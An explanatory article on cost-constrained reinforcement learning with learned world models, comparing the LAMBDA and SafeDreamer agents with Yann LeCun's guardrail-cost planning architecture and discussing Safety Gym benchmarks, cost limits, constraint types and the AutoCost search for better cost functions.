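# Cost-constrained reinforcement learning with learned world models, and what it shows about guardrail costs

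## What cost-constrained agents, world models and guardrail costs are

Cost-constrained reinforcement learning trains a software agent, such as the controller of a robot, to do a task well while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, under a limit. The agent incurs a cost, usually 1, on every time step in which it does something its designers have labelled unsafe. Some of these agents also learn a world model, which predicts the results of an action, including the reward and the cost. The best-studied are LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, and the agent that Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe in *SafeDreamer*.

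Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has proposed a similar design for much more capable AI systems. They would plan their actions with a world model and stay safe through guardrail costs, which are hard-wired functions that score every predicted state of a plan. An unsafe plan would get a high cost, so the system would pick another.

### Reward, cost and the limit

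In one example task, a small wheeled robot must reach a goal on the far side of a room without driving through hazard areas marked on the floor. The standard benchmarks consist of simulated tasks much like this one. The state at each time step consists of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. The action is the command the robot sends to its motors. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in modern systems it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. After each action, the state changes by rules the robot does not know in advance, and the robot receives a reward, for instance for how much closer it has moved to the goal. An episode is one run from a random starting state to a fixed last step.

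Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as maximising a reward signal by trial and error, and recommend it where judging behaviour is easier than producing it. For example, scoring a drive across the room is easier than writing down the right motor commands for every layout.

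So far nothing keeps the robot out of the hazards. If the shortest way to the goal crosses one, the reward favours crossing it. Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to solve this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. First, a designer who knows how much danger is acceptable cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce that amount. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to meet safety requirements during training, when a robot learning by trial and error will sometimes try dangerous things.

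They recommend keeping the task and the safety requirement apart, in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$, and the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d.$$

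Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and $d$ is the cost limit, which a person chooses. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything random: the starting layout, how the room responds and the policy's choices. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Huang and colleagues use a version that has no last step and gives later steps less weight, but the structure is the same.

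The cost is usually 1 when the state belongs to a set of harmful states and 0 otherwise (As et al.). The constraint then limits the expected number of steps per episode spent in harmful states.

Because the constraint applies to expected cost, a policy can satisfy it while exceeding the limit in individual episodes. Suppose the straight line to the goal takes the robot through a hazard for three steps, a detour avoids the hazard, and the cost limit is 2. A policy that always drives straight has an average episode cost of 3, which exceeds the limit. A policy that drives straight in half its episodes and takes the detour in the rest averages 1.5 and satisfies the constraint, although half its episodes still contain three unsafe steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about any single trajectory.

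### World models and their two uses

An agent can solve a CMDP without a model of its surroundings, by acting, observing the reward and the cost, and adjusting its behaviour. As and colleagues object that this takes a very large number of real steps, many of them potentially harmful. In their alternative, the agent repeatedly collects records of what happened (a state, an action and the state that followed), fits a statistical model to them, and uses the model to improve its behaviour before collecting more.

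LeCun's shorthand for such a model, in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), is "state, action, next state". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give a fuller definition that covers safety as well. They start from the fact that an agent rarely has access to the true state. LAMBDA, for example, works from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a camera pointing forwards shows nothing of what lies behind the robot. The model therefore first compresses the history $h_t$ of observations and actions into a latent state,

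$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t),$$

and then predicts, from that latent state and an action, a distribution over what comes next:

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues also let the model predict the next observation and events such as the end of an episode. The agent can simulate a trajectory of the robot's drive, without moving the robot, by repeatedly feeding the predicted latent state back into the model with another action.

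The model predicts the cost $c_t$ because the agents do not know the cost function. As and colleagues treat both the reward and the cost as unknown and fit models to them, as they do for the robot's movement. No one tells the agent what a hazard looks like, so the cost predictor, which is part of the world model, has to learn this from the steps on which the agent incurred cost.

A latent state summarises the agent's history, and it can leave out information needed to choose a safe action. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in that information. For example, if a hazard has just passed out of the camera's view, a latent state that no longer includes it can still accurately predict the robot's progress towards the goal.

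An agent can use a world model in two ways. It can learn from imagination, as LAMBDA does, by simulating large numbers of trajectories and training its policy on them much as it would on real ones. When the robot later drives, the policy picks actions directly and doesn't need the model, though Wang and colleagues note that the policy can keep any biases in the imagined experience. The agent can also use the model to plan: before each action, it simulates many candidate sequences of actions from its current latent state, compares their predicted rewards and costs, and acts on the best. Wang and colleagues observe that a planning agent keeps using the model to make decisions for as long as it runs, and that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most.

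Huang and colleagues built versions of SafeDreamer for both, which they call background planning and online planning. Online planning takes computing time before every action, so they added the background version for settings that need fast responses. Because long simulations take a lot of computation, a planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, its planning horizon. It ignores any costs beyond that horizon unless it has another way to estimate them. Both agents learn a cost critic, which estimates the costs still to come after the simulated steps.

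### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop AI systems around world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He set out the underlying design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he presents as a vision assembled almost entirely from existing ideas. One of its motivating examples is a self-driving system that may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a person can foresee the skid and slow down.

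The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model predicts future states. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the cost module scores the states they lead to. A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

"Cost" is a wider word for LeCun than it is in constrained reinforcement learning. It covers everything the agent tries to minimise, the task included, and he describes it as the agent's level of "discomfort". The cost module adds up two kinds of term:

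$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired. For a robot, LeCun lists excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or chemicals, and low energy reserves, along with drives that help it learn, such as curiosity or an urge to stand up. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper, adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost, since the agent could then drift towards bad behaviour.

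The $TC_j$ belong to the critic, which is trainable. It retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time later, and learns to predict that cost from the state. This lets the agent anticipate distant consequences without simulating every step in between. LeCun's slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022) describe this module as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning.

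The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, and can change them so that the agent concentrates on different subgoals at different times. LeCun makes each function $IC_i$ immutable, but not its weight.

To choose an action deliberately, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Perception computes the current state $s_0$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow.
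4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, either by following the gradient (the direction in which the total falls fastest) or by some other form of search, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the total is low.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and stores the states and their costs for the critic.

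The agent then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the system to plan the best course over a limited period, carries out only the start of that plan, and then plans again from the system's actual state. Engineers also call this receding horizon control, because the end of the plan keeps moving forward. Replanning gives some protection against a faulty model, since the agent follows a mistaken plan only until the next observation, but it does not help if the first action was the harmful one.

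LeCun traces the method to the optimal control of the 1950s. The one difference he names in the position paper is that his world model and cost function are learned. This seems slightly inconsistent with an immutable intrinsic cost, but by "cost function" he most likely means the whole cost module, whose learned part is the critic. The agent can also train a fast, reactive policy to copy the planner's choices, so it doesn't have to plan every action.

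The name "guardrail costs" comes from the talks. In slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) applied guardrail costs to the entire predicted trajectory, and LeCun's Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) defined the terms. The task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In the diagrams the task cost reads only the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs read each state on the way there. With $G_i$ for the guardrail functions and weights as in the position paper, the planner looks for the actions that achieve

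$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i u_i\, G_i(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

For the robot, the first term could be the distance left to the goal and the second the number of predicted steps inside a hazard. The guardrails have to cover the whole trajectory because the final state can be flawless even if the robot passed through a hazard on its way to the goal.

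LeCun extends the scheme to unpredictable environments by letting the model produce several possible futures for the same actions, so that the planner can prepare for the average one or the worst. He extends it to long tasks by stacking planners. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the upper level plans to get to the airport, the lower level plans how to leave the building and find a taxi, and guardrails apply at both levels. He proposes this design as a way to build systems that are controllable and safe by design, in contrast to systems that developers make safe by fine-tuning.

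The latest version, in LeCun's lecture *World Models* (2026) at Brown University, keeps the same diagram. In it, LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control, and to use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the critic. He expects human-level machines of this kind to be some way off. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they are on a good path.

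### The two designs side by side

Most parts of one design have a counterpart in the other.

| Function | LAMBDA and SafeDreamer | LeCun's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the situation | Latent state, learned from observations | State representation from a perception module |
| Predicting what follows | Learned world model | Learned world model |
| Scoring the task | Learned reward predictor, summed over the steps | Task cost on the final predicted state |
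| Scoring safety | Cost predictor, learned from costs the agent incurred | Guardrail costs, hard-wired, on every predicted state |
| Looking past the planning horizon | Cost critic and reward critic | Trainable critic |
| Combining task and safety | Maximise reward with expected cost at or below a limit | Minimise a weighted sum |
| Setting the weight on safety | Lagrange multiplier, which follows the cost up and down (in all but one version of SafeDreamer) | Configurator |
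| Choosing the action | Trained policy in LAMBDA; trained policy or search over action sequences in SafeDreamer | Search over action sequences, with an optional policy that copies the result |

The main difference between the two designs is that the first uses a limit and the second a sum. The first also maximises reward while the second minimises cost, but that is only a difference of sign. Suppose that within the robot's planning horizon, the straight route leaves it 1 metre from the goal after three unsafe steps, while the detour leaves it 4 metres away after none. With a guardrail weight of $u$ per unsafe step, the straight route scores $1 + 3u$ and the detour scores 4. The planner picks the lower score, so it takes the detour if $u$ is greater than 1 and drives through the hazard if $u$ is less. A summed penalty thus excludes a plan only if it outweighs the plan's advantage on the task.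 Ray and colleagues wanted to spare designers from guessing this trade-off. In a CMDP, the designer sets the tolerable amount of cost and the training procedure finds the weight.

In practice, though, the gap is narrower. The Lagrange multiplier is a weight on cost, which the procedure raises when cost exceeds the limit and lowers when cost falls below it. So at any moment, an agent like LAMBDA is also pursuing a weighted combination of reward and cost. LeCun's equations have no limit, and so no rule that adjusts the weight according to the cost the agent has incurred.

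LeCun's wording leaves room for something stricter. The Brown slides describe a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", the usual phrasing for a constraint. The Harvard slides instead describe a planner that minimises its objectives, which fits a sum. If LeCun means a true constraint on every predicted state, a guardrail would forbid plans that a CMDP with a limit above zero allows.

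The designs also differ in where the safety score comes from. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer estimate the cost from experience, so their estimates can be poor in situations they have rarely encountered. A guardrail function doesn't rely on such an estimate, and further training cannot weaken it, but someone has to write it. That looks feasible for force or temperature, which sensors measure directly. It looks harder for a hazard that appears only in camera images, because the function must then identify the hazard from a learned representation.

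Whether the function that computes the safety score is hard-wired or learned, its input is learned. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the state that perception produces or the states that the world model predicts, and the cost predictors of LAMBDA and SafeDreamer take a latent state. If that state no longer represents the hazard behind the robot, a hard-wired function can't detect it any better than a learned one.

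Huang and colleagues' introduction cites LeCun's 2022 architecture as a forerunner that combined a world model with costs for the agent's discomfort, though SafeDreamer's machinery comes from Dreamer, an existing family of world-model agents. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer are relevant evidence because they are working agents in which a safety score on learned, predicted states steers behaviour, and researchers have measured how much cost they still incur. How far these results apply to guardrail costs depends on whether the remaining unsafe steps come from the learned cost predictor, which LeCun would replace, or from the learned states and predictions, which he would keep.

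## Specifying the safety cost and its limit

The designer of a CMDP has to specify which events incur cost and how much cost is acceptable. Many researchers take the cost events from the Safety Gym benchmark or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, and choose the limit themselves.

### The benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 alongside the paper by Ray and colleagues. In each of its simulated environments, a robot does a task in a cluttered space. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk as well as navigate.

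In the Goal task, the robot must reach a marked circle, which then moves to a new random position. In the Button task, it must touch whichever of several buttons is lit, after which another lights up. In the Push task, it must push a box into a circle. The robot earns a reward each time it succeeds and smaller rewards for progress.

Every combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot doing the Goal task at level 1. The robot incurs cost in five ways:

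| Object | What it is | What incurs cost | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that offers no resistance | Entering it | All tasks |
| Vase | A small block that moves when hit | Touching or moving it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it | Push, level 2 |
| Gremlin | A fast-moving object | Touching it | Button |
| Wrong button | Any button that is not lit | Pressing it | Button |

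In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combine all of these into a single cost of 1 per unsafe step. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its cost is the number of those steps that are unsafe. This cost doesn't reflect severity. Brushing a vase for one step adds the same cost as one step of a head-on collision with a gremlin, and a robot that stays in a hazard for 25 steps incurs the same cost as one that has 25 separate one-step collisions.

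The simulator rearranges the objects at random at the start of every episode, drawing their positions from a continuous range, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing. A test episode therefore measures how well an agent handles a new arrangement of familiar objects, and gives little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar objects.

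Safety Gym relied on a software package whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares four authors with SafeDreamer, rebuilt the benchmark on a maintained physics simulator. It kept Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks and added two more robots, a model racing car and a four-legged Ant. It also added more realistic scenes for agents that see only camera images, environments with several agents, and new tasks. In the Velocity tasks, for instance, a robot earns reward by moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit.

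Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints omit considerations that matter when people and AI systems work together, and that simulation results may not carry over to real applications. In *GUARD*, a rival benchmark, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticise Safety Gym because it has no drones or robot arms and its contact physics is crude, with objects that don't bounce off each other.

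### Three measures

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures, and Huang and colleagues use the same ones for SafeDreamer. The first two come from running the agent for $K$ episodes and averaging:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t} r_{i,t}, \qquad \hat{J}_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t} c_{i,t}.$$

Huang and colleagues evaluate the final policy by its average reward and average cost per episode, measured at the end of training over ten episodes in which the agent does no learning. The two measures should be read together because a robot in these tasks starts clear of any obstacle and, as Huang and colleagues point out, could avoid all cost by standing still.

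The third measure is the cost rate, which covers the whole of training. If training lasts $N$ steps,

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t.$$

Ray and colleagues admit that using the cost rate to measure safety is potentially controversial. They prefer it to total cost because it allows comparison between training runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to a measure that counts only cost above the limit, because an unsafe step carries the same risk whether or not it pushes the cost over the limit. They acknowledge that a run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 gets the same rate as one that stays at 25, and that averaging over a very long run can hide a dangerous start.

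A low cost rate can still mean many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps. A cost rate of 0.025, or an average cost of 25 per episode, would mean 250,000 unsafe steps over that training.

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it, one beats another if it does better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

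Researchers use "violation" in two ways. Ray and colleagues use it for a limit breach, which they score as the amount by which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, so an agent averaging 24 unsafe steps per episode under a limit of 25 has a violation of zero. Other researchers use it for any unsafe step, meaning any step that incurs a cost. An agent can take thousands of unsafe steps during training without breaching the limit.

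### The limits of 25 and 2

Ray and colleagues set the limit to 25 in all their experiments, which allows up to 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. Ji and colleagues kept that number, and it became the convention.

The limit is harder to meet in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. These agents averaged 48 unsafe steps per episode in PointGoal1, 151 in PointButton1 and 399 in CarButton1. To meet a limit of 25, an agent must take about half as many unsafe steps as the PPO agents in PointGoal1 and 94% fewer in CarButton1.

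For SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues chose a limit of 2 in the tasks with camera images, which allows 0.2% of steps to be unsafe. They imposed the same limit on the agents they compared it with, which meant lowering LAMBDA's limit from 25. They didn't set the limit to zero because small errors in the learned cost estimates would then put even safe plans over it.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any limit above zero where a single failure would be a catastrophe. They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is tolerable if it stays low on average. But they argue that no collision with a person is acceptable, and that a positive limit in such cases becomes a setting researchers tune to make training work instead of a statement of what they want. A limit of zero would remove the ambiguity because cost is never negative, so its average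 can be zero only if unsafe steps have zero probability.

Ray and colleagues defend limits partly on the grounds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This seems right for the kind of harm they have in mind, but it is hard to see why that point would be 25 steps of collisions. The number works well enough as a common standard for comparing algorithms, but meeting it doesn't make an agent safe in the everyday sense.

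### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A has an episode cost of 25 in each of 100 episodes. Agent B has no unsafe steps in 95 episodes and 500 in each of the other five. Both average 25, so both meet the limit, although B acts unsafely for half the steps in those five episodes.

A short test can easily miss this. If 5% of B's episodes are bad, ten test episodes have a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of including none of them, and B would then appear to have no cost.

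Other kinds of constraint do tell A and B apart. Ray and colleagues mention several that fit into the CMDP framework. A chance constraint limits the probability that the episode cost reaches some threshold $C$:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t \ge C\Big) \le \delta.$$

A constraint on how often an episode's cost reaches $C$ does not limit how bad those episodes are, so five episodes at 500 count the same as five that only just reach $C$. A worst-case-tail constraint instead limits the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of medical treatment policies, where the concern is rare but severe side effects.

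Stricter constraints limit the cost itself rather than its average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes constraints on the total cost that must hold in practically every episode, and instantaneous constraints that must hold at every time step. Researchers have used instantaneous constraints for problems such as planetary exploration and healthcare. Per-state constraints are similar but set a separate limit for each state the agent might be in. If a safe step has a cost of 0 and an unsafe step has a cost of 1, an instantaneous constraint with a limit below 1 forbids all unsafe steps.

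Taking the 100 episodes as fully representative of each agent, the results are as follows:

| Constraint | Example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average episode cost at most 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Chance | At most 1% of episodes above 25 | Meets it | Fails, at 5% |
| Worst-case tail | Worst 5% of episodes average at most 25 | Meets it | Fails, at 500 |
| Every episode | No episode above 25 | Meets it | Fails |
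| Every step | No unsafe steps | Fails in every episode | Fails in 5% of episodes |

Which agent is better depends on the kind of harm. If each unsafe step adds a little wear, they are equally bad. If the first collision destroys the robot, A loses it in every episode and B in one out of 20, yet A meets the chance and tail constraints in the table and B violates them. With a threshold of one unsafe step, the chance constraint would favour B. So a designer who picks a constraint type also assumes something about how harm adds up.

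Most researchers still use the average cost. One reason, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. Methods for estimating one also work for the other, and theorists have proved guarantees for several algorithms.

Constraints on every step are harder to enforce because the agent must know what an action will lead to before taking it. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes a method for this called a safety layer, which uses a learned linear model to predict how an action will affect the cost on the next step. It replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. If the prediction is wrong, the actual cost can still exceed the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints,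 which a designer can write as a formula and check numerically, from implicit ones, which the agent must learn a function to check.

### A limit instead of a fine

*Safety Gym*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, illustrates Ray and colleagues' argument against fixed penalties with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. If the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

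The right fine for a collision is hard to guess. Suppose a careful car completes 8 trips a day without collisions, while a reckless one completes 12 and has one collision. At $10 a trip, careful driving earns more only if the fine is above $40. If the fare doubles, the fine has to exceed $80. The designer would also have to know how many extra trips reckless driving allows, which nobody knows before the car has learned to drive. An acceptable collision rate doesn't depend on the fare or the number of extra trips.

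The argument is convincing as far as it goes. It assumes, though, that the designer can already recognise a collision and count it.

### Does a cost function only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues themselves raise the objection that constraints just move the specification problem from one function to another. AI safety researchers worry that a designer will write a reward function that looks correct but leads to harmful behaviour. A constrained agent still needs a reward function, as well as a cost function. If the designer makes a mistake in the cost function, such as leaving out some kind of harm, the agent can be unsafe while staying within its limit.

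They reply that nobody has to write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes the don'ts easier to learn and reuse. A reward function for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling doodads, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

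Safety Gym offers some support for the second part, because its hazards work the same way in all three tasks and for all three robots, while the reward function changes with each task.

But the benchmark also contains counterexamples. Pressing a button earns a reward when the button is lit and incurs a cost when it isn't, so this prohibition depends on the robot's current goal. The prohibitions also don't always carry over from one level of a task to the next. In PointGoal1, the robot can knock into the single vase without incurring a cost, but in PointGoal2, touching a vase does incur one. The same goes for the single pillar in PointPush1. These choices were presumably meant to make level 1 easier, but an agent that learned there that vases are harmless would have the wrong cost function for level 2.

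Even "do not strike a human" needs qualifying if the tasks vary enough. For example, a robot giving chest compressions has to press hard on someone's body. Adding an exception for this would make the prohibition depend on the task, so the safety cost would no longer be cleanly separate from the task objective. LeCun's guardrails also rely on the conjecture that the two can be kept separate, since he wants the guardrails to stay fixed while the task objective changes.

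When a prohibition does transfer to new tasks, its mistakes transfer too. If the designer forgot to penalize broken vases, the penalty will be missing from every later task. Reuse makes it more worthwhile to get a cost function right and gives people more chances to notice errors, but it doesn't correct them.

Reusing a cost function in a new task doesn't ensure that an agent will respect it there. Ray and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent that learns a new goal may forget how it met the old safety requirements. SafeDreamer's results don't resolve this, since Huang and colleagues trained it from scratch on each task.

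### Searching for a better cost function

The objection concerns cost functions that describe the wrong thing. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found in *AutoCost* that a cost function can be poor for training even when it correctly identifies every unsafe state.

They started from a puzzling result in Safety Gym, where they trained agents with two common algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. The average episode cost fell to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither algorithm reached zero when the limit was zero, even after training had converged.

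He and colleagues first tried simple fixes. One was a negative limit, which no policy can meet. CPO then reached zero cost at a limit of −1, but with a large loss of reward, and PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. Another was to charge the robot whenever it moved closer to the nearest hazard:

$$c(s_t) = \max\big(d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t),\, 0\big),$$

where $d$ here means the distance to the hazard. The idea was to give the agent a warning before it enters a hazard, since the usual cost gives no signal until it's too late. PPO-Lagrangian got close to zero with good reward. CPO reached zero, but its reward suffered badly. A version without the maximum did worse, because the robot incurred negative cost whenever it moved away from a hazard, which made the zero limit meaningless.

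They then automated the search. AutoCost keeps the original cost and adds a second one, computed by a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers from the robot's readings of nearby unsafe objects. The search works like this:

1. Generate 50 random versions of the added cost.
2. Train one agent with each of the two algorithms on every version.
3. Rank the versions by how much of the *original* cost the trained agents still incur, and keep the best 10%. Once more than 10% achieve zero, keep those with the highest reward.
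4. Make altered copies of the survivors and repeat from step 2.

The search used only one environment, in which the Point robot does the Goal task among hazards. With the winning cost function, both algorithms converged to policies with zero original cost, both in that environment and in three others not used in the search, which involved the Push task, pillars or both. Both algorithms also reached zero with the Car robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian did with Doggo, because CPO failed to learn the task. Reward fell somewhat because the agents became more cautious.

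This is decent evidence for Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions transfer, though only between similar settings. The tasks changed, but the robot still had to avoid unsafe objects, which it detected with the same kind of sensor. He and colleagues say that the cost function they found is tied to Safety Gym's features.

Mapping the added cost around a hazard showed that it penalized the robot for being just outside the edge, so the search had reproduced the safety margin. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also brought the original cost to zero, but the robot earned much less reward, and setting the margin required knowing the hazard's size and the robot's exact distance from it.

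The agents trained on the combined cost but never got it down to its limit of zero. They breached the limit because the robot entered the margin around the hazard, though it stayed out of the hazard itself. A designer may therefore need two cost functions, one that defines harm and a more cautious one for training.

AutoCost can only find the second. It evaluates every candidate by the original cost, so if the designer forgot to include vases in that cost, the search won't favor candidates that protect them.

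## Learning a world model that predicts the cost

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer learn to predict cost from the camera images, rewards and costs that they receive at each step.

### From camera image to predicted cost

Both agents use a recurrent state-space model, a type of world model that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its latent state has two parts: a memory $h_t$ of what happened earlier and a code $z_t$ for what the latest image shows. (Both symbols have narrower meanings here than in the general definition of a world model above.) Each time step goes as follows:

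1. A recurrent network computes the new memory from the previous memory, code and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. A second network predicts the code from the memory alone, without the new image: $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$.
3. The encoder computes the actual code from the memory and the new image $o_t$: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$.
4. Three decoders take the latent state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ and estimate the image, the reward and the cost. The third of these is the cost predictor.

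The agent simulates the future by skipping step 3 and using the predicted code instead of the actual one. It doesn't need to decode images, because the reward and cost predictors take the latent state as input.

Once a hazard is out of view, only the model's memory can hold its position. Huang and colleagues reduced this dependence in their Safety-Gymnasium experiments by using a rear view as well as a front view.

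The code is also much smaller than the image. In SafeDreamer it consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each, so it holds at most 268 bits. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image takes up about 98,000 bits. The encoder therefore has to leave a lot out, and the training loss determines what it keeps.

### The training loss

The world model learns from a store of the agent's past experience. For each update of SafeDreamer's model, Huang and colleagues draw 64 sequences of 16 steps from the store and adjust the model to reduce

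$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\Big(-\beta_o \ln p(o_t \mid s_t) - \beta_r \ln p(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta_c \ln p(c_t \mid s_t) + \alpha_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat{z}_t\big] + \alpha_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat{z}_t)\big]\Big).$$

The first three terms train the decoders for the image, the reward and the cost. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to what happened, so confident mistakes add the most. If the robot incurs a cost, a cost decoder that put the chance at 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one that put it at 1% adds about 4.6. All three terms have a weight of 1, but the image consists of 12,288 numbers and the cost is a single number, so the image term probably influences the latent state the most.

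The last two terms make the future predictable. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the code computed with the image to the code predicted without it. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. The term with weight $\alpha_p = 0.5$ moves the prediction towards the actual code, and the term with weight $\alpha_q = 0.1$ moves the actual code towards the prediction. If $\alpha_q$ were large, the encoder might learn to ignore the image, because that is the easiest way to produce predictable codes.

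The image decoder also lets people inspect what the model predicts. Huang and colleagues gave SafeDreamer's model 25 images as context, followed by only a list of actions, and decoded its predictions for the next 45 steps. In PointGoal2, the decoded images showed the robot steering around an obstacle.

### Why cost is hard to learn

Unsafe steps are rare, and they become rarer as the agent improves. In PointGoal1, 3.4% of LAMBDA's training steps were unsafe, compared with 1.1% of steps in test episodes at the end of training. A cost predictor that labeled all those test steps safe would be 98.9% accurate but useless for avoiding hazards.

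As and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They knew that Safety Gym's cost is always 0 or 1, so they made the cost predictor a yes/no classifier, which outputs a probability $p_t$ that the step is unsafe. They also gave unsafe examples more weight in its loss. With a weight $w$ above 1, such a loss has the form

$$-\,w\,c_t \ln p_t - (1 - c_t)\ln(1 - p_t).$$

As a side effect, the weight makes the predictor overestimate risk. If the true chance of a cost is $p$, the output that minimises this loss is $wp/(wp + 1 - p)$. With a weight of 10, a true chance of 2% gives an output of 17%. For a safety cost, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it can make an agent avoid acceptable routes.

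Huang and colleagues tested different weights on unsafe steps in SafeDreamer, training the background-planning version for 1 million steps in PointGoal1 and 2 million in PointGoal2. Higher weights tended to reduce the cost faster. The researchers suggest that the weight corrects the imbalance, which speeds up the cost predictor's learning. This is plausible, but an agent that overestimated every risk would also incur less cost, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

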